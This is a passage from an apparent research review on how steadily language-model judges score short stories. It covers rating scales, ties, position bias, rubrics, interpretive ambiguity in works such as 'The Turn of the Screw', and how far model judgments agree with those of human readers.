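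The scale's labels also affect the score. Padolsey reports that one text averaged 1.68 for sexism on a scale from 1 to 5, and the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale from A to E.

### Ties

A tie between two stories can mean that the judge model can't distinguish them or that the scale is too coarse to show the difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found many ties of the second kind. With 20 possible scores, two answers to the same prompt got identical scores 67 percent of the time. When the judge directly compared 3,662 tied pairs in which a reference measure preferred one answer, it chose a winner for 97.9 percent and was right 78.5 percent of the time.

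A ban on ties adds variance when a model would otherwise score stories equally. Suppose a model would give Otsuka's ten stories the same score, but the rule makes it assign them ten different whole numbers at random, with the required ten points between highest and lowest. Each story's score then has a variance of at least 9, or a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the model would score one story clearly highest and the other nine equally, the top story keeps its place and only the other nine move around. The rule therefore adds the most variance to stories that have close rivals in the batch.

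In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove that forced choices can't show how often a judge is guessing between stories it rates as equal. Suppose a judge picks story A over story B in 60 percent of sessions. It might prefer A in 60 percent and B in 40 percent, with no ties, or it might prefer A in 20 percent, see a tie in 80 percent and guess evenly. The recorded choices would look the same. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) lets its judges answer "no preference" because a forced choice between equals would only add noise.

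### Stories judged alone or together

A judge comparing two stories may favor one because it comes first or second. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the answer shown first won most sessions on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini, but on only 17 with GPT-4.1-mini. In Padolsey's tests of eight models, the second response won about 61 percent of the time.

Running both orders separates a judge's preference for a position from its opinion of the stories. Zhang and colleagues do this with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two choices. Suppose a judge picks story A 80 percent of the time when A comes first and 50 percent when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0. Their average, 0.69, reflects the judge's opinion of the stories and corresponds to choosing A 67 percent of the time. Half their difference, also 0.69, is the effect of position. A researcher who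 ran only the first order would put the judge's preference for A at 80 percent instead of 67.

The pattern is less predictable with more than two texts. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) had two models rank short texts presented in random order in a single prompt. Qwen's 72B model ranked the first text last in 67 percent of its humor rankings and 37 percent of its persuasiveness rankings. With five texts per list, this would happen 20 percent of the time by chance. The effect disappeared in some other settings.

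The closest evidence on long prompts comes from *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon Nova Pro scored passages from 0 to 3 for how well they answered a search query. The models distinguished relevant from irrelevant passages fairly consistently throughout prompts with 30 passages, but almost lost this ability toward the end of prompts with 90. The longest of these prompts had about 24,000 words, nearly the same length as Otsuka's ten stories together. But 90 short passages are quite different from ten stories, relevance is easier to define than literary quality, and all three models are old.

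Models scored passages more accurately in batches than one by one when Korikov and colleagues shuffled the passages each time and averaged 15 scores per passage. The other passages in the batch probably gave the models something to compare with.

Shuffling the stories changes which ones look unsteady. Suppose half the models in a panel take 4 points off whichever of ten stories comes first, and have no other bias. If the same story always comes first, the bias adds a between-model variance of 4 to that story and nothing to the other nine. If the order is random, the bias adds a variance of about 0.8 to every story, nearly all of it session noise. The fixed order makes one story look controversial because it comes first, as may have happened to story A in Otsuka's study.

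### Does a strict rubric buy agreement too cheaply?

A detailed rubric (a written scoring guide) with narrow questions seems to solve many of these problems. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes locking the rubric's wording and tying each score to evidence in the text. But judges could then agree by ignoring whatever makes a story good. For example, Chekhov's "The Lady with the Dog" ends with the lovers' greatest difficulties still ahead of them. Every judge could agree that the ending doesn't resolve the conflict and mark the story down for it, even though the open ending is one of the story's strengths.

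*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) shows that this problem also affects human raters. Three students of Korean literature scored 30 essays with a 100-point rubric, and the essays by language models got the higher total. The study concludes that the total reflects what the rubric rewards, and that the models' essays weren't better in every respect. A rubric can also influence verdicts independently of the text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a program given the rubric but not the answer predicted judge models' verdicts better than chance. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since some criteria are harder to meet than others, but it means that judges can agree partly because they share a rubric.

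Defenders of strict rubrics can reply that a vague criterion doesn't protect literary judgment, because it leaves someone else to decide what the words mean. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes this point about a rubric OpenAI uses to detect political bias. People with different politics understand terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints" differently, and the judge model has to choose one meaning.

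Judge models can also agree closely on a question that the rubric leaves open. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners with three models on essays from the Thai bar exam. One answer reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive citation, and the marking rules didn't cover that case. The examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, while the models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The models noticed the omission too. Someone who looked only at the models' scores would have seen a steady item and missed the gap in the rules.

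Which side is right depends on the rubric, and a researcher can test a given rubric. Judges score the same stories with the vague rubric and the strict one, while readers who have seen neither rubric choose the better story from each pair. If the strict rubric lowers the variance and its scores predict the readers' choices at least as well as the vague rubric's scores do, the judges had mostly been disagreeing about the task. If its scores predict the choices worse, the strict rubric has probably left out something readers value.

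If the models give similar scores for prose, plot and character but different overall scores, they are weighting the parts differently, and the researcher can set those weights explicitly. A researcher could also test whether the strict rubric measures prose by rewriting a good story in flat prose without changing its events. If both versions get the same score, the rubric isn't measuring the prose, even if the models' scores match closely.

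## Are stories open to several readings scored less steadily?

Even with a clear rubric, judges can disagree when a story supports more than one reading. If a judge model reads a death as murder in one session and as an accident in the next, it may give the story different scores. This is a plausible explanation for unsteady scores, but no known study has measured both how open to interpretation stories are and how much the scores of the same stories vary, so the evidence comes from people's responses to literature and from models' interpretations of other texts.

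### What makes a story open

Interpretive openness is the degree to which a text supports several defensible readings. It differs from criterion ambiguity, which lies in the instructions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings because people can interpret the instructions differently. This can happen even when a story's meaning is plain.

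In *Seven Types of Ambiguity*, Empson (1930) called any nuance of wording ambiguous if it "gives room for alternative reactions to the same piece of language". Umberto Eco applied a similar idea to whole works in a 1962 book translated as *The Open Work* (Eco, 1989). Campbell, in *Educating Openness*, summarizes the distinction between a closed text, which leads an average reader to one expected meaning, and an open one, which encourages several. Eco thought the structure of an open work still limits what it can mean. Readers may also disagree about a story because the writer forgot to say who is speaking, but that story is muddled rather than open.

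The German theorist Wolfgang Iser emphasized gaps, places where a text leaves out something the reader has to supply. He built on the work of the philosopher Roman Ingarden, who wrote of "spots of indeterminacy." *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) describes these as places where the text remains partly undefined. Louise Rosenblatt, an American scholar of reading, called reading a transaction, meaning that the literary work comes into being when a particular reader meets a text. On this view, a story's openness depends partly on who is reading it. Two judge models might therefore differ both in which reading they choose and in whether they find more than one.

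### Two readings of "The Turn of the Screw"

Henry James's "The Turn of the Screw" (1898) is a standard example. A young governess looks after two children, Miles and Flora, in an isolated country house. She sees the ghosts of two former servants and becomes convinced that they want to harm the children. In the last scene she tries to make Miles face one of the ghosts, and he dies in her arms.

Makarenkov and Segalovitz (2020), in *Sensing Ambiguity in Henry James' "The Turn of the Screw"*, set out the evidence for each reading. The governess describes a dead valet she had never heard of so exactly that the housekeeper recognizes him, which suggests the ghosts are real. But the children deny seeing anything, and the housekeeper sees nothing even when the governess points, which suggests the governess is imagining them. She is also short of sleep and recovering from a long illness.

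Makarenkov and Segalovitz then tried to measure the ambiguity. A literary scholar chose a list of words for each reading, such as "apparition" and "evil" for the ghosts and "nerves" and "fancy" for insanity. The researchers trained word embeddings on James's complete works, which gave each word a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. They used these to calculate how similar the story's words were, on average, to each list. The averages were nearly equal, at 0.198 for ghosts and 0.205 for insanity, and the two rose and fell together from chapter to chapter.

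This is weak evidence of openness. The researchers tried several pairs of word lists and, for the chapter analysis, used the pair that gave the closest match. With another pair, the figures were 0.236 and 0.203. They also didn't run the test on an unambiguous story. An ordinary ghost story with a terrified narrator would probably contain plenty of words from both lists, so the method can't yet pick out the open stories in a batch.

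### When two readings produce two scores

For different readings to make scores unsteady, judges must actually take different readings, and those readings must lead to different scores. Suppose there are only two readings, every model has the same difference between its scores for them, and every model runs the same number of sessions. Then:

**variance from readings = (difference in score)² × *p* × (1 − *p*)**

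Suppose six models score a story at 85 when they take the ghosts as real and 75 when they take them as imaginary. *p* is the share of all sessions that take the first reading. The table leaves out every other source of variance.

| How the six models read the story | Between-model variance | Within-model variance |
|---|---|---|
| All of them always choose real ghosts | 0 | 0 |
| Three always choose real ghosts, three always choose imaginary ones | 25 | 0 |
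| Each model chooses at random in every session | 0 | 25 |
| Each model considers both readings and gives the average score, 80 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the scores could not tell the first row from the last, because a model that never accounts for the second reading scores as steadily as one that accounts for both.

In Otsuka's study, the raw variance of the least steady story was about 87 higher than that of the steadiest. Under the formula, two equally common readings would add that much on their own only if their average scores differed by nearly 19 points, yet the average scores of all ten stories lay within 8 points of one another. Such a gap is possible if one reading makes the ending brilliant and the other makes it pointless, but it seems large for an ordinary ambiguity.

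Openness can also affect scores through differences in taste. Two models may both identify an ending as unresolved, but one may treat this as a strength while the other marks it down as unfinished. This difference in taste would remain even if both models identified exactly the same possible meanings in the story.

### Does meaning affect people's judgments of merit?

Ambiguity can make people disagree when the question depends on what a text means. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had nine people judge whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can be a worry or an announcement, so people disagreed about whether it contradicts "The cat was not hit by a car". Agreement on ambiguous examples was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.67 when the researchers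 rewrote the sentences to have one meaning. However, they had chosen examples where the two meanings led to different answers, and two readings of a story may still lead to the same score.

Research on pictures gives some support to the idea that shared meanings lead to shared tastes. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* describes an experiment by Vessel and Rubin in which people's preferences agreed much more for real-world images than for abstract ones. Vessel and Rubin attributed this to abstract images meaning different things to different people. Rodway, Kirkham and colleagues (2016) also report, in *The Development of Shared Liking of Representational but not Abstract Art*, that people's associations overlap more for representational art. But abstract and realistic pictures differ in many other ways, so these findings don't isolate the effect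 of ambiguity.

The closest experiment on fiction is *Literary processing and interpretation* (Dixon, Bortolussi and colleagues, 1993). It used "Emma Zunz", Jorge Luis Borges's story about a woman who kills the man she blames for her father's ruin. The narrator often admits not knowing what she thought or did. The researchers changed 17 passages, about 5 percent of the words, to remove this uncertainty. For example, "Perhaps it comforted her" became "It comforted her".

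Psychology students read one version twice. After each reading, they rated from 1 to 7 whether it was good literature, whether they enjoyed it and whether they would recommend it. The table shows the sum of the three average ratings, which can range from 3 to 21.

| Version of "Emma Zunz" | After first reading | After second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with an uncertain narrator | 10.9 | 13.4 |
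| Edited, with a certain narrator | 12.0 | 13.3 |

The original scored about a point lower than the edited version on the first reading and caught up on the second, though each group had only about two dozen students. Most of the difference in gains came from students who read for pleasure at least three hours a week. Rereading raised the original's score by 2.8 points more than the edited version's among these students, and by 0.4 points less among those who read less.

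So the narrator's uncertainty seems to have mattered only to some readers, which could make scores vary between judges. But Dixon and colleagues compared average ratings and didn't test whether the original divided readers more. It's also unclear whether a judge model is more like a first-time reader or a rereader, since it receives the story once but can go back over it in its reasoning.

Openness may also lower a story's average score. In *Neural substrates of ambiguity and beauty in haiku poetry* (Hitsuwari and Nomura, 2026), 39 people rated the beauty of haiku and slightly preferred the less ambiguous poems. Hitsuwari and Nomura's earlier research found that experts saw less ambiguity in haiku than novices did and didn't mark poems down for being ambiguous. *Expressive intent, ambiguity, and aesthetic experiences of music and poetry* describes contradictory findings for visual art, with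 people preferring high ambiguity in some studies, a moderate amount in others, and little or none in still others. If judge models score open stories lower, those scores will have more room to rise, which alone could increase their variance.

The history of "The Turn of the Screw" suggests that openness to several readings need not make a story's scores unsteady. Critics argued for decades about whether the ghosts were real, but both sides thought the story worth arguing about. According to Makarenkov and Segalovitz, most critics since the 1980s have treated the ambiguity as deliberate. Someone who admires the story because James never settles the question can give it the same high score whichever reading seems more likely that day.

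### Models often settle on one reading

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, tested how models interpret ambiguous social situations. They wrote 24 prompts, such as one about a supervisor who had been unusually cold in two meetings, and gave each prompt once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. Only 9 of the 72 responses preserved the uncertainty.

That standard was strict, because a response failed if it recommended any action that made sense under only one interpretation. The system prompt had also asked the models to be helpful, which invites advice. Only 29 responses gave a single account of what had happened, but 63 used words such as "maybe" while favoring one interpretation, so most of the hedging was superficial. One researcher coded all the responses. They date from March 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

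If judge models treat fiction this way, an open story could get steady scores only because every session overlooks the same alternative reading. Yuan and colleagues can't show whether that would happen, because each model answered each prompt only once. A model might confidently choose one reading in one session and a different one in the next. Different models may also settle on different readings. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that models disagreed with one another more on political texts that divided human coders.

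Newer models still have trouble with ambiguity. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 236 questions written by experts in language and literature. In one, a speaker promises a lot of backstory and gets the reply "Drop the lore man", which could mean "tell me" or "leave it out", and an answer had to give both meanings for full credit. Human graders gave the models an average of 35.1 percent of the available credit on literary analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol graded a separate set of answers to reworded questions, and gave the literary answers 83.7 percent for relevance but 27.6 percent for covering the expert's points.

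Answers that develop only one reading would have low coverage, but other omissions would lower it too. The averages also include weak models, two of which had not been trained to follow instructions. Claude Fable 5, the best model, scored 72.3 percent overall. But Foster and colleagues concluded that even the strongest models continued to struggle with ambiguity.

The problem is especially relevant to stories like James's, where the interpretation depends on whether to believe the narrator. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models and found that classifying unreliable narrators was very difficult for them. A judge model that always treated the governess's account as true would always interpret the ghosts as real, and its scores would be steady.

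People also like to settle what a story means. *The open work and the closing reading*, a study of school discussions of complex short stories, examines the tension between open texts and readers' "desire for closure". However, a class contains many readers, who may settle on different readings.

Models may also write fewer open stories than people do. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model clues in Dixit, a game in which a good clue lets some but not all players identify a picture. For one card, a person wrote "Let it go", while a model wrote "A woman in a long blue cloak". The six models' clues were consistently too specific, and prompting the models to think about the other players only partly helped. If the same is true of fiction, a batch of machine-written stories may contain too few open ones to show whether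 openness affects how steadily stories are scored.

### Other explanations for an unsteady story

High variance alone doesn't show that a story is open to several readings, because other properties could also produce it. The table shows the pattern we would expect from each after removing differences in severity. Nobody has tested the full set of predictions on fiction.

| Property of the story | Between-model variance | Within-model variance | Written comments |
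|---|---|---|---|
| Open to several readings | High if models settle on different readings | High if a model changes its reading between sessions | Different accounts of what happens, with scores that follow the account |
| Strong in some ways, weak in others | High | Usually low | The same strengths and weaknesses, but different emphasis |
| Middling quality | Low | Moderate, and higher if the batch has close rivals | Mild praise and mild complaints that hardly change |
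| Unusual form | High | Low if each model's taste is settled | One model praises a feature that another criticizes |
| Famous text | Low | Low | The author's name, or familiar critical opinions |

A story with mixed strengths and weaknesses can get different scores from different models because they weight qualities such as prose and plot differently. Within one model, those weights should be fairly stable, unless the critique happens to begin with the prose in one session and the plot in the next. Middling stories can vary for other reasons. Their scores are far from the maximum, so they have room to rise, and in a ranking they usually have more neighbors to trade places with.

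There is some evidence that models differ in how much they reward a distinctive style. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, rewrote five famous passages in various ways and had models score them out of 10. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores by about 0.4 points with both DeepSeek R1 and QwQ. Replacing the author's voice with neutral prose lowered them by 2.3 points with DeepSeek R1 and 4.5 with QwQ, although QwQ scored only four of those rewrites, once each. With DeepSeek R1, the drop ranged from 5.7 points for Virginia Woolf to 0.4 for George Orwell. Models might therefore score an experimental story differently even if its meaning is clear.

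Recognizing a text, by contrast, makes a model's scores steadier. In another part of the study, DeepSeek R1 scored 30 texts, from well-known novels to anonymous forum posts. In its reasoning, it named the author or work for six of them, including four of the five passages from novels. Those four averaged 9.5 out of 10, while the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8. Across five runs, the standard deviation of a text's scores averaged 0.33 points, but it was zero for four of the five passages from novels.

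Fame may explain the steady scores, since a model that recognizes *Beloved* can draw on what critics have written about it. But these passages were also very good, so their scores may have been steady because they were near the top of the scale and had little room to vary. Moëll doesn't report whether the four steadiest passages were the four that the model had named. Imitations of the five authors averaged 7.8 points, compared with 9.3 for the originals, but the imitations were probably worse, which could explain the gap.

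"The Turn of the Screw" is a poor test case because current models have almost certainly seen it in training, along with a century of argument about it. They might describe both readings without working out either from the text, and give it a steady high score because it is a classic. Otsuka's original stories avoided this problem.

A model's comments are useful clues, but they don't reliably show what determined a score. DeepSeek R1's reasoning often included praise for precise vocabulary, even though simplifying the vocabulary hardly changed its scores. Similarly, a model's comments might list an unresolved ending as a flaw even if the ending didn't lower the score.

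### An experiment that would decide it

The best test would change a story's openness and as little else as possible. Writers would produce at least 20 new stories, each in three versions. One version would leave the central question open, and the other two would settle it in different ways. In a ghost story, one of those two would confirm that the ghost was real, and the other would show that the narrator had imagined it. The three versions should be the same length and differ in only a few sentences.

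Human readers would first check that the open version supports both readings and that the three versions are about equally good. A fourth version, with a similar number of edits that don't affect the meaning, would show how much scores change from rewording alone. As a related control, Dixon and colleagues added the same kind of uncertain phrases to a true-crime story and found almost no effect on how much its ratings improved with rereading.

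At least six models from different companies would then score every version in ten or more fresh sessions, with one story per request and caching turned off. Researchers would ask the same models what happened in the story in separate sessions, because a model that has just given an interpretation may score the story differently. The question should allow for more than one answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* makes this point about an American judge who asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", a question that assumes there is only one. Researchers could ask the model to explain the ending in its own words and to estimate how likely each reading is.

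Many stories are needed because variance is hard to measure precisely. If two versions were equally steady and their scores followed a normal distribution, ten sessions of one model for each version would still show one with at least twice the variance of the other about a third of the time. Low session noise would make the effect of multiple readings easier to detect. On one creative-writing guide, Rajendhran and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's repeated scores for a story had an average standard deviation of 2.2 points, a variance of roughly 5. Two equally common readings that differed by 5 points would add 6.25 to that variance, more than doubling it.

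The scores of the closed versions can be used to predict how much variance openness should add. Suppose the closed versions score 84 and 74, and the models choose the first reading of the open version in 70 percent of the separate sessions. The formula then predicts an extra variance of 10² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21. If the variance of the open version's scores is about 21 higher than that of the closed versions' scores, different readings are probably the cause. If the readings vary but the scores don't, the models rate the story about the same whichever reading they choose.

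If the open version's scores vary more even though the models describe its ending in the same way, the models probably differ on whether an unresolved ending is a strength. If every model chooses the same reading every time, steady scores would show only that the models had treated the story as having one reading. The researchers could then point out both readings in the prompt and have the models score the story again.

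## Do models split on the same stories that divide human readers?

If models disagree about a story because of the story's own properties, it should tend to divide people too, but there is no reason to expect this if the disagreement comes from differences in how companies train their models. Testing this requires knowing how much people agree about fiction, and they often agree very little on single stories.

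### How much readers agree about one story

Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, a study from 2024, used the HANNA collection of 1,056 short stories, each with ratings from three people on six criteria. They calculated the intraclass correlation of the three people's average rating, and did the same for three sessions of Beluga-13B, a small open model. The reliability of one reader follows from the reliability *R* of the average:

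**reliability of one reader = *R* / (3 − 2*R*)**

| Criterion | Average of three readers | One reader | Average of three Beluga-13B sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

A single reader's engagement rating therefore mostly reflected things that other readers didn't share. A narrow range of quality can't explain this, because Beluga-13B's average coherence rating was 3.55 out of 5 for the human-written stories and 1.31 for those from one of the older programs. The human figures are imprecise, though, with margins of about ±0.3 for coherence and relevance.

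The last column compares one model with itself, while the human columns compare different people. Two models could each be as steady as Beluga-13B and still disagree about every story.

Part of the disagreement between readers is private taste, one person's lasting preference for particular stories. This is the human equivalent of the story-by-model interaction. Vessel and Rubin's experiment found more shared taste for real-world images than for abstract ones. For fiction, the HANNA figures give only an upper limit on private taste, because the 78 percent of the variance in engagement ratings that readers didn't share also includes how harshly each reader scores, careless reading and passing moods. Separating these would require the same people to rate the same stories again some weeks later.

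Readers agreed much more about which program wrote the best stories. On average, one reader's ranking of the programs had a correlation of 0.73 with the ranking from everyone's combined ratings, though this is slightly too high because the combined ratings included that reader's own. Averaging over many stories removes much of the individual taste and noise, but also the information about which stories divided readers.

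### Experts and other readers

Psychologists who study creativity usually ask experts in the field to judge the work. In the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile described in 1982, experts rate the works and researchers rely on their collective judgment. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) cites Amabile's work as showing that expert writers agree closely when they rank poetry and prose.

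*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas) used this technique on 431 stories of about five sentences, written by 59 people and 60 models. Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience served as experts. Their intraclass correlations were between 0.62 and 0.90, depending on the question. The non-experts' correlations, with five ratings per story, were between 0.43 and 0.71.

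However, the two groups preferred different stories. On a five-point scale for creativity, the experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher than the models' stories, while the non-experts rated the models' stories 1.19 points higher. The experts also had to guess whether each story came from a person or a model, and they were right 94 percent of the time, so their ratings may partly reflect who they thought the author was.

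A larger experiment found a similar gap with better writers. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programs, imitate the styles of 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one machine passage. Three of the writers judged each pair without knowing which passage was which, and never judged their own work. Five lay readers also judged each pair. Each group's verdict was its majority vote.

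The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of pairs, and the lay readers did so in 44.0 percent (66 of 150). The lay majority for machine writing mostly reflects a lack of shared taste. Tossing a coin for each pair would give a result at least as far from half as theirs about one time in six. The lay readers also hardly agreed with one another, with a kappa between 0.07 and 0.22 for writing quality and style, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the experts on writing quality.

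The judges' reasons help explain the difference. Lay readers often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for writing long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, imagery and syntax, and often picked out the same flaw independently. These experts had similar training, so a panel of critics, editors and novelists from several countries might agree less.

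The gap nearly closed when Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the books of 30 of the authors. Experts then preferred the machine passage in 62.2 percent of 90 pairs, and lay readers in 68.9 percent. The two groups could still have chosen different winners in as many as 62 of the 90 pairs, so the similar totals don't show that they agreed about particular passages.

A story can divide readers in two ways. Readers within one group may disagree, or members of each group may agree with each other but not with the other group. If three experts all prefer one passage and five lay readers all prefer the other, each group's judgments look perfectly reliable, and only a study that recruits both groups will find the disagreement.

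### Texts that divide both people and models

The best evidence that people and models struggle with the same items comes from political science. Nakamura and colleagues took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text discussed taxes or used moral rhetoric, from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models and the three researchers themselves answered the questions using a codebook of written definitions and rules. The researchers were PhD students who did no practice round and didn't discuss difficult cases.

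Krippendorff's alpha among the humans was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. The models tended to agree more with the humans when the humans agreed more with each other. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the humans' alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the humans' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

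To compare individual texts, the researchers set aside one human at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. In the seven more reliable studies, the models matched the third human's answer on about 89 percent of clear texts and 66 percent of ambiguous ones. In the less reliable studies, the figures were 81 and 65 percent.

When three people disagree on a yes-or-no question, they always split two to one. The 66 percent means that on texts that divided the human readers, the models gave the majority's answer about two thirds of the time and the minority's answer about one third.

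The models also disagreed more with one another on these texts. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with Gini impurity, the chance that two answers drawn at random from the 13 models differ. In the more reliable studies, it was 0.075 where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 where the humans split. For yes-or-no answers, Gini impurity is exactly twice the variance, so the between-model variance was more than three times as high on the texts that divided people. Even on those texts, the models usually had a large majority for one answer, since 0.250 is roughly what a vote of 11 models to 2 would produce.

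Texts that divide models also tend to divide people. The researchers had 165 online workers answer the same questions about the ten texts in each study on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The Gini impurity of the workers' answers was 0.14 higher on the texts where the models agreed least. A panel of models can therefore predict, to some extent, which texts will divide people it has no data on. Most models' answers also changed more with small changes to the prompt on texts that divided the humans, so variation within a single model is another clue.

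Some of the disagreement came from the codebook. For a question about an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and the humans and models classified the same texts again. Agreement among the humans, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the humans. The humans had an advantage because they had written the new rules and seen the texts before. The models had no memory of the first round, so their improvement is better evidence that the original rules were vague. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer codebook.

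### Would the same happen with literary merit?

The result should carry over best where a story's score depends on what the text says. If the text leaves unclear whether a character died, both readers and models may split on whether the ending works. The difficulty then comes from the text itself, as it does in deciding whether a speech contains moral rhetoric.

Models should match human splits less well when readers disagree about taste. Two readers may agree about everything that happens in a quiet story about a divorce and still disagree about how good it is, perhaps because one of them has been through a divorce. Models differ in taste too, since they weight qualities such as plot and originality differently. But nobody has shown that their tastes differ in the same ways people's do, so a story might divide readers by age or experience while every model gives it an 82.

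Yes-or-no labels also exaggerate small differences, as rounding scores to whole numbers does. When a text only just fits a definition, people and models may both split on its label, even if their impressions of it are as steady as for any other text. Such borderline cases may explain part of the overlap in Nakamura and colleagues' data, so the overlap could be smaller for 0–100 story scores.

### When models agree with each other but not with readers

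*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that agree with each other also tend to agree with people. Its most informative data were 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer. The first three columns show the average correlations between individual judges.

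| Criterion | Two people | Two models | One model and one person | Shared opinions of models and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Invented facts | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

If models and people had the same standard and differed only by noise, the third column would be close to the first two. It is much lower for the first two criteria, which the paper classes as subjective. The last column makes a standard correction for noise by dividing the third column by the square root of the product of the first two. It estimates how well the average scores of very large panels of similar models and similar people would match. For the quality of the language, the estimate is only 0.58.

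Adding more models therefore can't close the gap. Mukherjee and colleagues treat each judge's scores as an arrow and measure the angle between arrows, which is smaller when the scores are more highly correlated. On language quality, a single model was on average 75.4 degrees from the average of two people, and the average of the five models was 67.6 degrees from it. They project that an unlimited number of such models would reach 66.5 degrees, still farther away than a third person at 64.4. On meeting the task's requirements, two models together were already closer than a third person.

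These judges were scoring practical answers, often in languages with less training data, and poor command of a language could make models miss the same things. The gap also ranged from large in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu. Only one criterion was verifiable, so it's hard to be sure that subjectivity caused the gap.

Ismayilzada and colleagues found a sharper version of the same problem with stories. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rated the 431 short stories, and their intraclass correlations for creativity and related qualities were between 0.86 and 0.94, higher than those of either human group. The average ratings for creativity were:

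| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Three models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

For a typical machine-written story, the models gave a steady score above 4, while experts and non-experts were 1.3 points apart. A reader could not tell from the models' scores alone that the story divided people. Models and non-experts both tended to give higher scores to stories with a large vocabulary. Experts tended to give higher scores to stories that differed from others on the same prompt, but the models tended to score those stories lower.

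The models' high coefficients are also weaker evidence of agreement about individual stories than they seem. If there were about as many human stories as machine ones, the gap between the two kinds accounts for roughly two thirds of the variance in the models' average creativity ratings. Models that agreed on little except a preference for machine writing could therefore still have a fairly high coefficient.

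### How often models choose the story readers prefer

*LitBench* tests models against the taste of a large online community. Fein and colleagues collected 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction to a shared prompt. In each pair, the story with clearly more upvotes had been posted later, so its lead didn't come from having more time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won about as often as the shorter one.

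Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose judge, chose the more popular story 73 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for GPT-4.1 and 58 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Models that the researchers trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78 percent, which suggests that the community's taste has patterns that general-purpose models miss. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

It's unclear how good 73 percent is, because Fein and colleagues didn't test how often one human reader would choose the more popular story. If readers agree as little as HANNA's raters did, a typical reader might not do better. Upvotes also don't show how much readers disagreed, since a story with 200 upvotes may have pleased nearly everyone who read it or a third of a much larger audience. The benchmark leaves out pairs with similar numbers of upvotes, and readers were probably most divided on some of those.

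A smaller test did record individual choices. For each of 40 prompts, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories each, and one of the trained models picked the best and the worst. Between 10 and 13 people then compared the two. They chose the story the model had picked as best 57 percent of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41 percent, a small gap for two stories picked from opposite ends of such a large set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted the readers' choices no better than chance. Either these readers had little taste in common, or the stories were too similar for shared taste to affect their choices.

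### The selection trap

Testing models on the stories that divide readers can make a model look better than it is. Suppose every story is either good or bad, and each reader independently judges it correctly 80 percent of the time. Three readers judge a batch of stories, and a fourth, equally accurate reader judges the same batch separately.

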